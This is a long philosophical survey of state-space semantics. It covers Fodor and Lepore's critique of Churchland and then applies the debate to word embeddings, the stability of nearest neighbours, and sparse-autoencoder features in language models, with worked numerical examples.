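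Park (2012), in *The Churchlands' Theory of Representation and the Semantics*, answers differently on Churchland's behalf, arguing that a network forms its own standard of similarity as it learns. This fits the sonar network, since nobody specified which differences between echoes were important. Its standard was not arbitrary either, because the network would have given wrong answers if its hidden layer had not registered the relevant differences.

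Park's answer works for one layer of one trained network, but a network or brain has many layers, and distances can change from one to the next, as with the crab's eye and arm angles. Churchland would still have to say which layer's distances determine similarity of meaning. He could say that each layer has its own contents, so a face might resemble another in shape at one layer and in expression at a later one. That is reasonable for perception but less helpful with the concept DOG, which people apply to barks, photographs and printed words, and which may not belong to any single layer.

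Learning also produces units and connection strengths, not axes that stand for redness or fruit. So although Park's answer gives a reason for using one set of axes, it doesn't explain what, if anything, those axes mean.

### A circle and a regress

Suppose we keep the colour space and give APPLE a high value for redness. On Fodor and Lepore's reading, this means that the inference from "it is an apple" to "it is red" helps to make APPLE the concept it is. The inference can have exceptions, as long as most apples are red. RED therefore contributes to the content of APPLE. If we then explain RED by its connection with apples, tomatoes and fire engines, we are explaining RED and APPLE in terms of each other.

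Giving RED a position in a further space, with dimensions such as brightness and warmth, only postpones the question, because BRIGHTNESS and WARMTH then need contents. Placing them in a third space would raise the same problem again. Older theories also had this problem, because they defined complex concepts by simple ones and did not explain the simple ones. Osgood and his colleagues avoided it by using axes whose labels their raters already understood. That is fine for measuring differences in meaning, but a theory of where meaning comes from cannot assume that understanding.

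A holist might object that explaining two concepts by each other is harmless. In algebra, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 each describe one unknown in terms of the other, and together they show that x is 6 and y is 4. Perhaps all of a person's concepts fix one another's contents in this way. But relations do not always have a unique solution. Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy both x − y = 2 and y − x = −2, for example. A holist therefore has to show either that the relations between concepts are rich enough to allow only one interpretation or that something outside the system rules out the others. Fodor and Lepore's charge of circularity is unjustified if it means that concepts can never explain one another, but Churchland had not yet shown either of these things.

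Ramalho describes a second regress, which arises when we compare two people. Churchland might say that their spaces need only be similar, not identical. Fodor and Lepore reply that spaces are similar only in some respect, so we need a standard for comparing them that tells us which respect counts. If that standard is also only similar for the two people, we need another. They argue that the comparison must eventually rest on something that is the same for both.

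### The charge of empiricism

Fodor and Lepore suspected that none of this worried Churchland because he implicitly assumed that only sensory properties could be dimensions. That assumption is a form of concept empiricism, the view that all concepts come from sensory experience. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that simple ideas copy impressions of the senses or feelings, and that the mind builds its other ideas out of the simple ones.

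Empiricism would answer both of their questions. APPLE belongs in a space of colours, rather than RED in a space of fruits, because colour is a sensory property and being a fruit is not. Empiricism would also stop the regress, because a dimension for redness needs no further space if it gets its content from the way the eyes respond to red things. According to João Fonseca, in *De uma Semântica Conceptual para uma Neurosemântica*, Fodor and Lepore even offered the empiricist a test by which two creatures have the same semantic space if their sense organs are identical in every detail.

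Fodor and Lepore rejected the position, and in 1999 they still called it a "recidivist and deeply implausible Empiricism". Ramalho repeats one of their examples, the concepts UNCLE and AUNT, which are clearly similar in meaning. The similarity has little to do with how uncles and aunts look, sound or smell. An uncle looks more like any other man his age than like an aunt. Uncles and aunts share a place in a family, and no sense organ responds to that. A space with only sensory dimensions seems likely to put UNCLE in the wrong place, however many dimensions it has.

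The diagnosis fits some of Churchland's examples better than others. The axes of his taste space can naturally be read as sweetness, sourness and so on, but those of his space for the cat's leg are joint angles. He had also rejected empiricism long before the dispute. Ramalho quotes his 1979 book, in which he argues that a language and the beliefs that go with it can keep their identity even if the senses connected to them change. Fodor and Lepore knew this, but complained that without empiricism he had nothing that could give the dimensions meaning. Fonseca reports that by 1998 Churchland had conceded that his original formulation might have contained something like Hume's empiricism.

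Prinz noted in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* that Churchland and his critics for once agreed in rejecting empiricism. Prinz himself defended empiricism there, continuing the work of his 2002 book *Furnishing the Mind*, which argues that concepts have a perceptual basis.

A modern empiricist need not accept everything in Hume, and can say that people think with representations that come from perception without saying that every concept has a definition in terms of what people can see, hear, taste, smell or feel. The example of UNCLE is very damaging to the claim about definitions. It does less harm to the claim about representations, because someone might keep track of who is an uncle through perceptible signs, such as what relatives call one another, even though being an uncle is not something anyone can see.

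Some evidence supports the weaker claim. Prinz cites a 2003 experiment in which Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Lawrence Barsalou asked people to verify properties of things. People did worse when they had to switch from a property that belongs to one sense to a property that belongs to another. This would be odd if knowledge of a thing's sound and taste were stored in the same non-sensory code. But the result concerns properties that people can perceive, so it leaves open whether perceptual dimensions are enough for UNCLE or DEMOCRACY.

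Prinz did not think his defence would settle the dispute in Churchland's favour, because empiricism raises new problems for state-space semantics. One appears in Fodor and Lepore's last paper. If red things can give a dimension its content by causing activity on it, dogs might give the concept DOG its content in the same way, and DOG's position in the space would then not help determine what it means.

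### Churchland's replies

Churchland first replied in 1993. According to Ramalho, he argued that Fodor and Lepore had misunderstood how networks form representations, rather than answering their objections one by one. He granted that exact sameness of content is hard to find when a representation involves millions of neurons and one person's neurons have no counterparts in another's. But he denied that contents are combinations of basic meanings fixed at the sensory neurons. He argued that two creatures might have essentially the same concepts even if they had no sense organs in common. On this view, a bat that detects a wall by echo and a bird that sees it could both represent it as an obstacle.

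They would share the effects of the representation. In this version of the theory, an activation vector counts as representing a wall because of what it leads to, including what the animal expects to perceive and how it moves. The meanings of the axes no longer matter, because Churchland sorts vectors by their consequences.

Fodor and Lepore replied in the same year that this only moved the old problem. Suppose one person reaches out to stroke a dog and another crosses the road to avoid it. They might have different concepts of a dog, or the same concept and different feelings about dogs. To decide between these, Churchland has to say which effects belong to the concept, which is as hard as saying which dimensions or inferences do. Ramalho, who is generally sympathetic to Churchland, finds this version of the theory notably fragile. It also gives up much of what made the geometry attractive,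 since we can measure the distance between two vectors but have no comparable way to measure how similar two sets of effects are.

Churchland's second reply, in 1996, is more direct. Fonseca reports that it is based on the face network, whose hidden units respond to blurred patterns. Nobody has a name for what any one of these units detects, and Churchland adds that networks normally represent things this way. If he is right, the request for the meaning of each dimension rests on a false assumption, because a space can separate faces very well even when no single axis stands for any property of a face.

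Researchers call this distributed coding, in contrast to local coding, where each unit stands for one thing. Fonseca compares local coding to an ordinary dictionary, in which tearing out the right page destroys the entry for "aeroplane". In a distributed dictionary, the information in each entry would be spread over all the pages, so tearing out one page would make every entry slightly worse but destroy none. Fonseca thinks Fodor and Lepore's question about what an axis means is mistaken in the same way as asking which word page 40 of the distributed dictionary defines.

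An example with two hidden units shows how this can work. Suppose that four photographs produce the following activity:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 2 minus unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second man | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First woman | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second woman | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Men and women alternate as activity on unit 1 rises (man, woman, man, woman), so no threshold on that unit separates them. The same is true of unit 2. But subtracting one unit's activity from the other's gives a positive number for both men and a negative number for both women, so an output unit that does this classifies all four correctly. The layer as a whole carries information about sex, although neither unit stands for it.

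A network's designers do not assign meanings to its hidden units either. Smolensky (1988) defines hidden units as those that take part in representing neither the input nor the output. They may still represent something, but nobody can find out what by looking up a label, as one can with the output units of NETtalk.

### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore had already considered the possibility that Churchland's dimensions were just neurons. In a passage Fonseca quotes from their first attack, they allow that he might stipulate that the dimensions always express neurological quantities. They say he is then not offering a semantics, because a semantics sorts mental states by their contents, not their causes. In 1999 they used this point to accuse him of confusing two kinds of space.

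For Fodor and Lepore, a position in a semantic space corresponds to beliefs. Putting DIAMOND near the top of an axis for hardness amounts to believing that diamonds are very hard, and on this theory that belief is part of having the concept. Positions in a neural space involve no such beliefs. Fodor and Lepore find both kinds of space in *The Engine of Reason*. The axes of the face space are labeled with facial features, while those in a later picture of NETtalk's hidden layer are labeled with cells. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, adapt another of Churchland's diagrams. In their version, two regions are marked as concepts, but the axes are marked only "dimension 1", "dimension 2" and "dimension 3", so the reader cannot tell from the labels which kind of space it is.

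The accusation is fair when applied to Churchland's face picture. He presented it as a simplified version of how people code faces, but adding more features to it would never produce the blurred patterns found in Cottrell's network.

Other writers have moved between the two kinds of space in the same way. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) describes a pattern of activity across hidden units as carrying information about white rabbits, depending on its values along dimensions for RABBIT and WHITE. If the coding is distributed, these dimensions cannot be the individual units. They might be directions that combine many units, like the difference between unit 2 and unit 1 in the photograph example.

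Calvo Garzon describes one method of looking for such directions, principal components analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Jeff Elman applied it to a network that read sentences one word at a time. When he plotted the activity along the second of these directions, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" appeared as two paths that he could compare word by word. The directions of greatest variation need not correspond to anything meaningful, so a researcher still has to discover what a direction is about by looking at the words or pictures that produce high and low values on it.

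Fodor and Lepore ask what makes a cell "neuron A". If it is the cell's physical identity, two brains could have matching sets of cells that function quite differently. If it is the cell's function, including its connections, then each neuron's identity depends on its relations to others, which is a kind of holism about neurons. This hardly matters within one brain, where a researcher can point to the cell, but it becomes a problem when Churchland compares brains.

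The photographs suggest that a theory of neural spaces does not need single axes to have meanings. We can replace the axes for the two units with an axis for their sum and another for their difference, dividing both by √2 to keep the same scale. The points then have new coordinates, but the distances between them stay the same. The first man, for instance, is √0.4, or about 0.63, from the second woman on either pair of axes. If Churchland explains meaning by the distances between points, he has no reason to care how the information is divided among the axes.

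In their own example, Fodor and Lepore replaced nose width with weight. This changed the distances because it removed one fact about each person and added another. Turning the axes adds and removes no facts, so the distances stay the same. Distances depend on which differences the axes together capture and how much activity each difference produces, not on whether each axis has its own meaning. The third step of Fodor and Lepore's argument therefore fails for neural spaces. Meaningless parts commonly form a meaningful whole, as the letters of "dog" do.

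But a word has a meaning only because people use it in a certain way. If the axes have no content, Churchland needs something else to give the points content, and their distances from one another may not be enough. Suppose a hidden space has two prototypes, one for mines and one for rocks. Each is the same distance from the other, so nothing in their relative positions makes the first a representation of mines and the second a representation of rocks. We know which is which because we know what produced the echoes and what the outputs are for.

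A space with many prototypes at unequal distances could give each point a unique place in the pattern. No two points could then be swapped without changing the distances, which would be a real advance on the two-point case. Churchland would still have to show that a place in a pattern amounts to a meaning. Fonseca thinks the demand for meaningful axes fails, but he also doubts that activation vectors of this kind are concepts. In a simple network, the hidden vector classifies the current input and is gone when the next one arrives, whereas someone with the concept of a dog can remember dogs or think about them when none is there. He quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's remark that responding to a stimulus is different from representing it.

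Churchland was inconsistent about how much he wanted to claim. In the 1996 reply, he said that connectionism was not meant to solve Fodor and Lepore's problem, which was about language, and that he was describing a kind of cognition found throughout the animal kingdom. But he continued to offer his theory as an answer to them. If the theory is only about how animals sort what they perceive, he can fairly refuse to say what each axis means, but he has not explained what makes a thought about dogs a thought about dogs. By 1998 he was claiming more, and he held that a point's content came from its causal relations to stable features of the environment as well as its position among other points.

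## Word vectors whose dimensions have no meaning of their own

Language models represent words as vectors, and usually nobody can say what a single number in a vector stands for. Distances between the vectors still match similarities of meaning well enough to be useful, so the models are a good test of Fodor and Lepore's demand for meaningful axes. The vectors come from distributional semantics, which represents a word by the words that tend to appear around it in a large collection of text (a corpus). Its central assumption, which the linguist Zellig Harris stated in 1954, is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. In *Distributional Semantics*, Boleda (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "dog", which both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet".

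### From counts to contexts

The simplest method is to count. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with a toy table of how often three words occur near three others:

| | Near "bark" | Near "paws" | Near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 4 | 48 | 2 |
| "dog" | 77 | 50 | 3 |
| "bird" | 10 | 0 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. Osgood and his colleagues had to get their numbers by asking people, whereas a computer can fill in this table from text alone. A full model has a column for every word in the vocabulary, so every word is a dimension as well as a point. The row for "dog" has values in the columns for other words, so it records how "dog" is related to them. This differs from the space that Fodor and Lepore warned would explain nothing, in which every concept is its own dimension and DOG has no value on any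 other concept's axis.

Each column counts how often words occur near a particular word, so it doesn't stand for a property of animals. For example, the sentence "fish have no paws" would raise the count for "fish" under "paws". Researchers often compress the table to a few hundred columns, each a mixture of many original ones, so a column no longer stands for even a single word.

Since about 2013, most researchers have taken their vectors from neural networks instead. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues introduced that year, has an input unit and an output unit for every word, with a smaller hidden layer in between. One version learns to predict a missing word from the words on either side. If there are 300 hidden units, each word's input unit has 300 connections to them, and the weights of those connections are the word's vector, or embedding. "Cat" and "dog" help to predict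 many of the same words, so training pushes their weights in similar directions and they get similar embeddings.

A word2vec embedding is static, so "bark" has the same vector in a sentence about dogs as in one about trees. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also start with a static vector for each word or piece of a word. Boleda describes these vectors as effectively the model's lexicon. The transformer then changes each vector to fit the surrounding text, mainly through a step called self-attention. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod 2026) treats this step as central to the design. The model multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score one word's relevance to another, it multiplies the first word's key by the second word's query, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores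 into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to form a weighted sum of the values.

Leaving out the matrices, suppose that "bark" starts at (1, 1), "dog" at (3, 0) and "tree" at (0, 3), and that "bark" gets a weight of 0.6 and the word before it 0.4. After "dog", the new vector for "bark" is 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (3, 0) = (1.8, 0.6). After "tree", it is (0.6, 1.8). The cosine between these two vectors for the same word is only 0.6. A real model repeats this step in each layer, adding the result to the existing vector and applying other operations in between. This produces a contextual embedding for each occurrence of a word.

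### The choice of measure

In the table of counts, the nearest neighbour of "cat" depends on how we measure closeness:

| | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "dog" | 0.61 | 73.0 |
| "cat" and "bird" | 0.06 | 66.1 |

"Cat" is much closer to "dog" than to "bird" by cosine, as we would expect, but it is closer to "bird" by Euclidean distance. Almost all of the Euclidean distance between "cat" and "dog" comes from the "bark" column. Without that column, the distance would be 2.2.

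The two measures disagree because "dog" has many more occurrences in the table than the other two words, 130 against 54 and 57. If we convert each row to proportions by dividing it by its total, the Euclidean distance from "cat" is 0.72 to "dog" and 1.19 to "bird", which agrees with cosine. If we instead scale every vector to a length of 1, the two measures always rank pairs in the same order, because the square of the distance is then 2 − 2 × cosine.

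Cosine does better here because it ignores how often a word occurs. Ignoring frequency is sensible, since a rare word can mean nearly the same as a common one, but nothing in the counts requires it. Fodor and Lepore argued that things are similar only in some respect, and that the axes specify the respect. The table shows that the similarity measure also helps specify it, even when the axes stay the same.

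### Meaning as a word's neighbours

Fodor and Lepore had asked for a principled distinction between the properties that serve as a space's axes and those that the space represents. Grindrod and colleagues reply that there is no such distinction to draw for word vectors, because their axes are not semantic properties. But the number of axes still has to be chosen, and two words could be close in a space of 300 dimensions and far apart in one of 301. Grindrod and colleagues think that experiments can settle the number. Too few dimensions lose part of the pattern, as a flat map loses the heights of mountains, and extra ones add nothing. According to *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026), studies have often found that words' nearest neighbours stop becoming more stable at about 300 dimensions.

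On Grindrod and colleagues' "differential" view, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, especially its nearest neighbours, rather than in its coordinates. If "know" is closest to "understand", "see" and "think" in two models, both represent it in much the same way, even if one has 100 dimensions and the other 300. Linguists already use neighbours in this way. William Hamilton and his colleagues trained vectors on texts from different periods and checked whether the neighbours of "awful" reflected its shift from "awe-inspiring" to "terrible". Grindrod and colleagues even suggest replacing the space with a network, which has no axes to interpret. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, they describe a network in which words are nodes and the strength of a link is how often two words occur together.

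The view also helps with one of Fodor and Lepore's examples. They imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska are alike, except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space therefore has a dimension that the second's lacks, and Fodor and Lepore say that similarity between such spaces is undefined. In a count model, we can give the second person a "Guadalajara" column full of zeros. This changes none of the distances or cosines between the words she knows, so we can compare each word's neighbours in the two spaces. We can match the columns because they are labelled with words, but the hidden units of two networks have no such labels.

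Grindrod and colleagues support their view by pointing out that rotating all the vectors together doesn't change how similar they are. For instance, the cosine between (3, 1) and (1, 3) is (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6. Turning both points by 45° about the origin takes them to (1.41, 2.83) and (−1.41, 2.83), and the cosine is still (−2 + 8) / 10 = 0.6. The Euclidean distance between the points also stays at 2.83.

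They are wrong to add that rotation preserves city-block distance, which is the sum of the differences along each axis. For the original points it is 2 + 2 = 4, and for the rotated points it is 2.83 + 0 = 2.83. Anyone who measured similarity this way would still have to defend one set of axes. The argument still holds for cosine and Euclidean distance, the usual measures for word vectors.

Stretching an axis is a bigger problem, because it can change cosines without changing anything a model predicts. Some versions of word2vec learn a second set of vectors for words as context, and the model's predictions depend on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every word vector by ten and divide the second coordinate of every context vector by ten. All the dot products stay the same. But if three words start at (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3,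 −1), the first is nearest to the third, with a cosine of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the second. After the change they are at (3, 10), (1, 30) and (3, −10), and the first is nearest to the second, with a cosine of 0.97, compared with −0.83 for the third.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that this freedom makes cosine similarities arbitrary for some simple linear models, and that for others the similarities depend on how training penalizes large weights. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is in the training, because the freedom disappears if every vector must have a length of 1. That is correct, but word2vec doesn't require this. In models like word2vec, a word's neighbours can depend on details of the training procedure that have no obvious connection with meaning.

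### Two tests of instability

Even if neighbours are the right thing to look at, they might change whenever the corpus does, which would revive the instability objection. Grindrod and colleagues ran two experiments to test this. The first used a count model of Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but uses only 5,317 different words. For each word, they counted the other words within ten places on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and counted again. The story increased the corpus by 0.3 per cent and added 94 new words, each of which became a new dimension.

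Stein uses "glass" twice, and Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. Its nearest neighbours changed completely, from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" in the novel alone to "saucer", "waiter" and "table" with the story added. "Know" hardly changed, since Stein uses it 1,405 times and Hemingway three times. Its cosine with "understand" rose from 0.9523 to 0.9528, and all its other listed cosines also shifted slightly, but its nine nearest words and their order stayed the same.

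The second experiment used word2vec and a much larger corpus. Grindrod and colleagues trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, with about 143 million words, and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 21 million. They compared "atomism", which is rare in Wikipedia, with the common word "can". *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) defines a word's stability as the share of its nearest neighbours that two models have in common. By that measure, ignoring capital letters, the published lists give these results:

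| | Uses in original corpus | Uses in added text | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "glass" | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| "know" | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| "atomism" | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |
| "can" | very common | very common | 10 of 10 |

For "can", the only change in order was that "tend" and "allows" swapped ninth and tenth places. Grindrod and colleagues present "atomism" as a word that changed noticeably, but it changed surprisingly little. It kept seven of its ten neighbours even though almost 99 per cent of its uses in the larger corpus were new. They suggest that a rare word becomes hard to move once the words around it have settled, and "atomism" fits that idea better than "glass" does.

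These experiments count against the strongest form of the instability objection, in which any change in the system changes every meaning. The cosines all change, but a word can keep its neighbours, just as an activation vector can move within a region. But the results for the common words are less impressive than they look, because three new uses of "know" could hardly outweigh 1,405 old ones.

Stable neighbours can also be poor guides to meaning. In Stein's novel, the second-closest word to "know" is "it", ahead of "see" and "think", probably because both words occur near many other common words. The closest word to "atomism" in both word2vec models is "hermeneutics", the theory of interpretation. This places "atomism" among the terms of philosophy but doesn't show what atomists believe. The second-closest word to "can" is "must", although being able to do something is very different from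 having to do it.

### Chance and missing documents

Word2vec starts from random weights, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, takes this as a sign that a single vector has no significance outside its own model. Some of the changes around "atomism" might therefore have occurred without the extra text. Grindrod and colleagues would have had to train several models on each corpus to separate the effect of the extra text from that of the random starting weights.

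*Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno 2018) had already reported doing this for four methods that were popular before transformers, including a version of word2vec. The six corpora came from American court opinions, newspaper articles and the online forum Reddit. For each method and corpus, Antoniak and Mimno trained 50 models on the documents in a fixed order, 50 with the order shuffled, and 50 on random samples. Each sample had as many documents as the original corpus, but some documents were repeated and, on average, about 37 per cent were left out.

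Shuffling made little difference beyond the variation between runs on identical text, but sampling made a large difference. In the opinions of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in one run included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus". In another run they included "abdomen", "stepfather" and "throat", and the two lists had no word in common. The 9,729 opinions contain about 20 million words, roughly as many as the philosophy encyclopedia, but opinions are long and a single case can contain many of the uses of a word, so the results depend heavily on which cases are sampled.

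The sampling experiment matches Fodor and Lepore's problem more closely than the addition of a story to a novel does. The enlarged corpus contained everything in the original, but no two people have heard or read all the same sentences. The sentences two people have encountered are more like two samples from one language, and Antoniak and Mimno show that such samples can give a word very different neighbours.

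The variation shrinks as the corpus grows, and averaging over about 20 samples gives reliable results. Averaging helps a researcher who wants to know how a court uses a word, but it is less helpful in explaining how two people understand each other, because each has learned from only one sample. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) also cites a finding that word vectors are more stable within one kind of text than between kinds. A lawyer and a sports reporter might therefore differ more than two lawyers do, even if they all read a lot.

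### Neighbours in today's language models

Contextual embeddings make it less clear which vector's neighbours we should look at. A word has a new vector at each occurrence and in each layer, and research reviewed in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that a word's vectors in different contexts become less alike in the upper layers. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that the neighbour view still applies because contextual embeddings also form a network of similarities. He concedes that they also carry much other information, including information about the rest of the text and about the world. One could treat the static vector as a word's standing meaning and the contextual ones as what it means on particular occasions. But the neighbours of one occurrence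 of "bark" are other occurrences in whatever texts a researcher runs through the model, so the choice of texts affects the result again.

A given cosine can also be high for one set of vectors and ordinary for another. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the static vectors of eight recent models and found average cosines between pairs of only 0.016 to 0.030, so two random vectors are almost at right angles. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last contextual vectors of different prompts. Their average cosine was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but about 0.8 in a Pythia model, so a cosine of 0.8 would be ordinary in the Pythia model and remarkable in the others. This favours the neighbour view, since a word's neighbours can be in the same order in two models even when the cosines are on different scales.

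However, such effects can also change which words are neighbours. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in the later layers of several older transformers, between one and five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity. In the worst cases, removing a single dimension produced a very different set of similar pairs. One common remedy is to subtract the average of all the vectors before comparing them, which is another reasonable decision about what to leave out. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) subtracts the average in six recent models, citing earlier evidence that the part word vectors share reflects word frequency more than meaning.

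Separately trained networks also agree more about which items are neighbours than about exact distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures of agreement give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real agreement. After correcting for this, they found that networks trained on different kinds of data still agreed about which items were close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found a similar contrast in networks for images and text, and showed that agreement about which items are related extends beyond close neighbours.

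In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained language models that differed only in their random starting points and compared their predictions. The predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words with more content. The results for "can" and "know" may therefore be better than we should expect for the nouns and technical terms that philosophers usually argue about.

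### What still needs choosing

Grindrod and colleagues meet Fodor and Lepore's original demand. A set of vectors can capture many similarities of meaning even though none of its axes means anything, and rotating the axes doesn't change the cosines between vectors. But Fodor and Lepore asked about axes because they wanted to know what makes one standard of similarity the right one. On the neighbour view, the standard depends on the corpus, the measure, how much surrounding text counts as context, and how many neighbours are compared. Researchers choose these by what works in practice. That is a sound way to build a tool, but it often relies on testing the vectors against judgements of which words are alike, made by people who already know what the words mean.

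The choice of corpus brings back the hardest problem for holism. Antoniak and Mimno looked up the neighbours of "marijuana" in three corpora. The neighbours included "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions" in the sports pages of the *New York Times*, "tobacco" and "caffeine" in a science forum, and "heroin", "kilograms" and "distribute" in the opinions of another appeals court. If neighbours determine meaning, judges and sports reporters mean different things by "marijuana". It seems more natural to say that they mean the same drug but have different things to say about it. A defender of the neighbour view would then have to separate the neighbours that belong to a word's meaning from those that reflect what people believe or care about, which requires the analytic/synthetic distinction. Grindrod and colleagues would probably accept that the meanings differ slightly and add that this does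 no harm. Whether it does depends on how similar meanings must be for people to communicate.

The vectors may also be evidence of meaning rather than its source, since "cat" and "dog" may occur in similar contexts because they already have similar meanings. Grindrod and colleagues recognise this possibility and set it aside. Their experiments cannot rule it out, because we would expect each word's vector to have the same neighbours either way.

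Finally, comparing neighbours requires a way to match them. When Grindrod and colleagues say that "know" kept its neighbours, they match "understand" in one model with "understand" in the other by its spelling. This is usually harmless for two models of English, though "glass" changed its main sense while keeping its spelling. Strictly, a holist should first check that "understand" means the same in both models by comparing its neighbours, and then the neighbours of those neighbours. Churchland cannot match activation vectors in two brains by spelling, because they have none. He has to pair them by some other means, such as showing both people the same things.

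## Interpretable features inside language models

The individual numbers in a word vector have no meaning that anyone can name, but a direction that combines many of them might have one. Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues found an early example in 2013. Subtracting word2vec's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The same change moves "boy" towards "girl" and "uncle" towards "aunt". So the space has something like a direction for gender, although none of its axes stands for gender.

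Researchers have since found millions of such directions, which they call features, inside large language models. They can describe many of these features in a few words. If words get their meanings from features, language models have the meaningful dimensions that Fodor and Lepore said Churchland needed. Their question of how to choose the dimensions would then become whether there is one right set of features.

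### More features than units

A layer of 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent far more things than that. Researchers had also noticed that some units respond to unrelated things, such as a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

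Suppose that a layer has only two units but needs three features, for blue things, for squares and for French text. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120° between any two of them:

- blue: (1, 0)
- square: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read how strong a feature is, we multiply the activation vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. These are the readings when different features are active at strength 1:

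| Active features | Activation vector | Blue | Square | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue and square | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activating blue alone gives a reading of −0.5 on the other two features. This interference is harmless if the network treats negative readings as zero. A blue square gives the highest readings on the correct two features, but at half strength. When all three features are active, their directions cancel out, and the layer is in the same state as when none are active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time, which is a reasonable assumption for most texts. Interference can also be much weaker in a real model, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

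Unit 1 takes part in all three features here, so asking what it means would be pointless. But the directions do have meanings, so this case supports Fodor and Lepore more than Cottrell's face network does. Grindrod, in his paper on sparse autoencoders, notes a complication for building word meanings out of such directions. If activating one feature always activates others slightly, we need a way to tell the features that belong to a word's meaning from noise.

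### How sparse autoencoders find features

In the example we chose the directions ourselves. In a trained model we know only the activation vectors and have to work backwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activation vectors from a few features at a time:

activation ≈ bias + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input. A strength can be zero but not negative. The bias is a constant vector. The first half of the autoencoder computes the strengths from the activation vector, and the second half adds up the directions. The full list of directions is called a dictionary.

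A network with this many features could easily learn to copy its input without finding anything of interest. Training discourages this with a penalty:

loss = (distance between the activation and its reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

A larger λ produces fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the strongest features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. The smallest had 768 features and the largest 98,304, but each averaged only about 35 to 44 active features at once.

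The autoencoder does not label its features, so researchers usually have another language model describe each feature from the passages in which it is most active. They can then test the description by having a model use it to predict where the feature will be active. These descriptions can be inaccurate. Grindrod found that a feature whose automatic description mentioned physical actions involving force or effort mostly responded to verbs about parts of the body, as in "her nostrils flared".

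Steering tests whether the model uses a feature. Researchers add the feature's direction to the activation vector as the model runs and see how the output changes. In 2024 Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude talked about the bridge constantly and even claimed to be the bridge. Grindrod points out that to get a visible effect, researchers often have to make the feature stronger than it would ever be by itself, and that steering can make a model produce nonsense. Even so, successful steering is evidence that the direction affects what the model does, which a good label alone cannot show.

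### Are word meanings made of features?

Grindrod examines what he calls the feature composition view, according to which a word's meaning in a language model consists of its features. "King" might combine features for being male, royal, a leader and the head of a family. The view could also explain how context changes a word's vector. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove features for ferocity and danger from "lion" and add some for softness.

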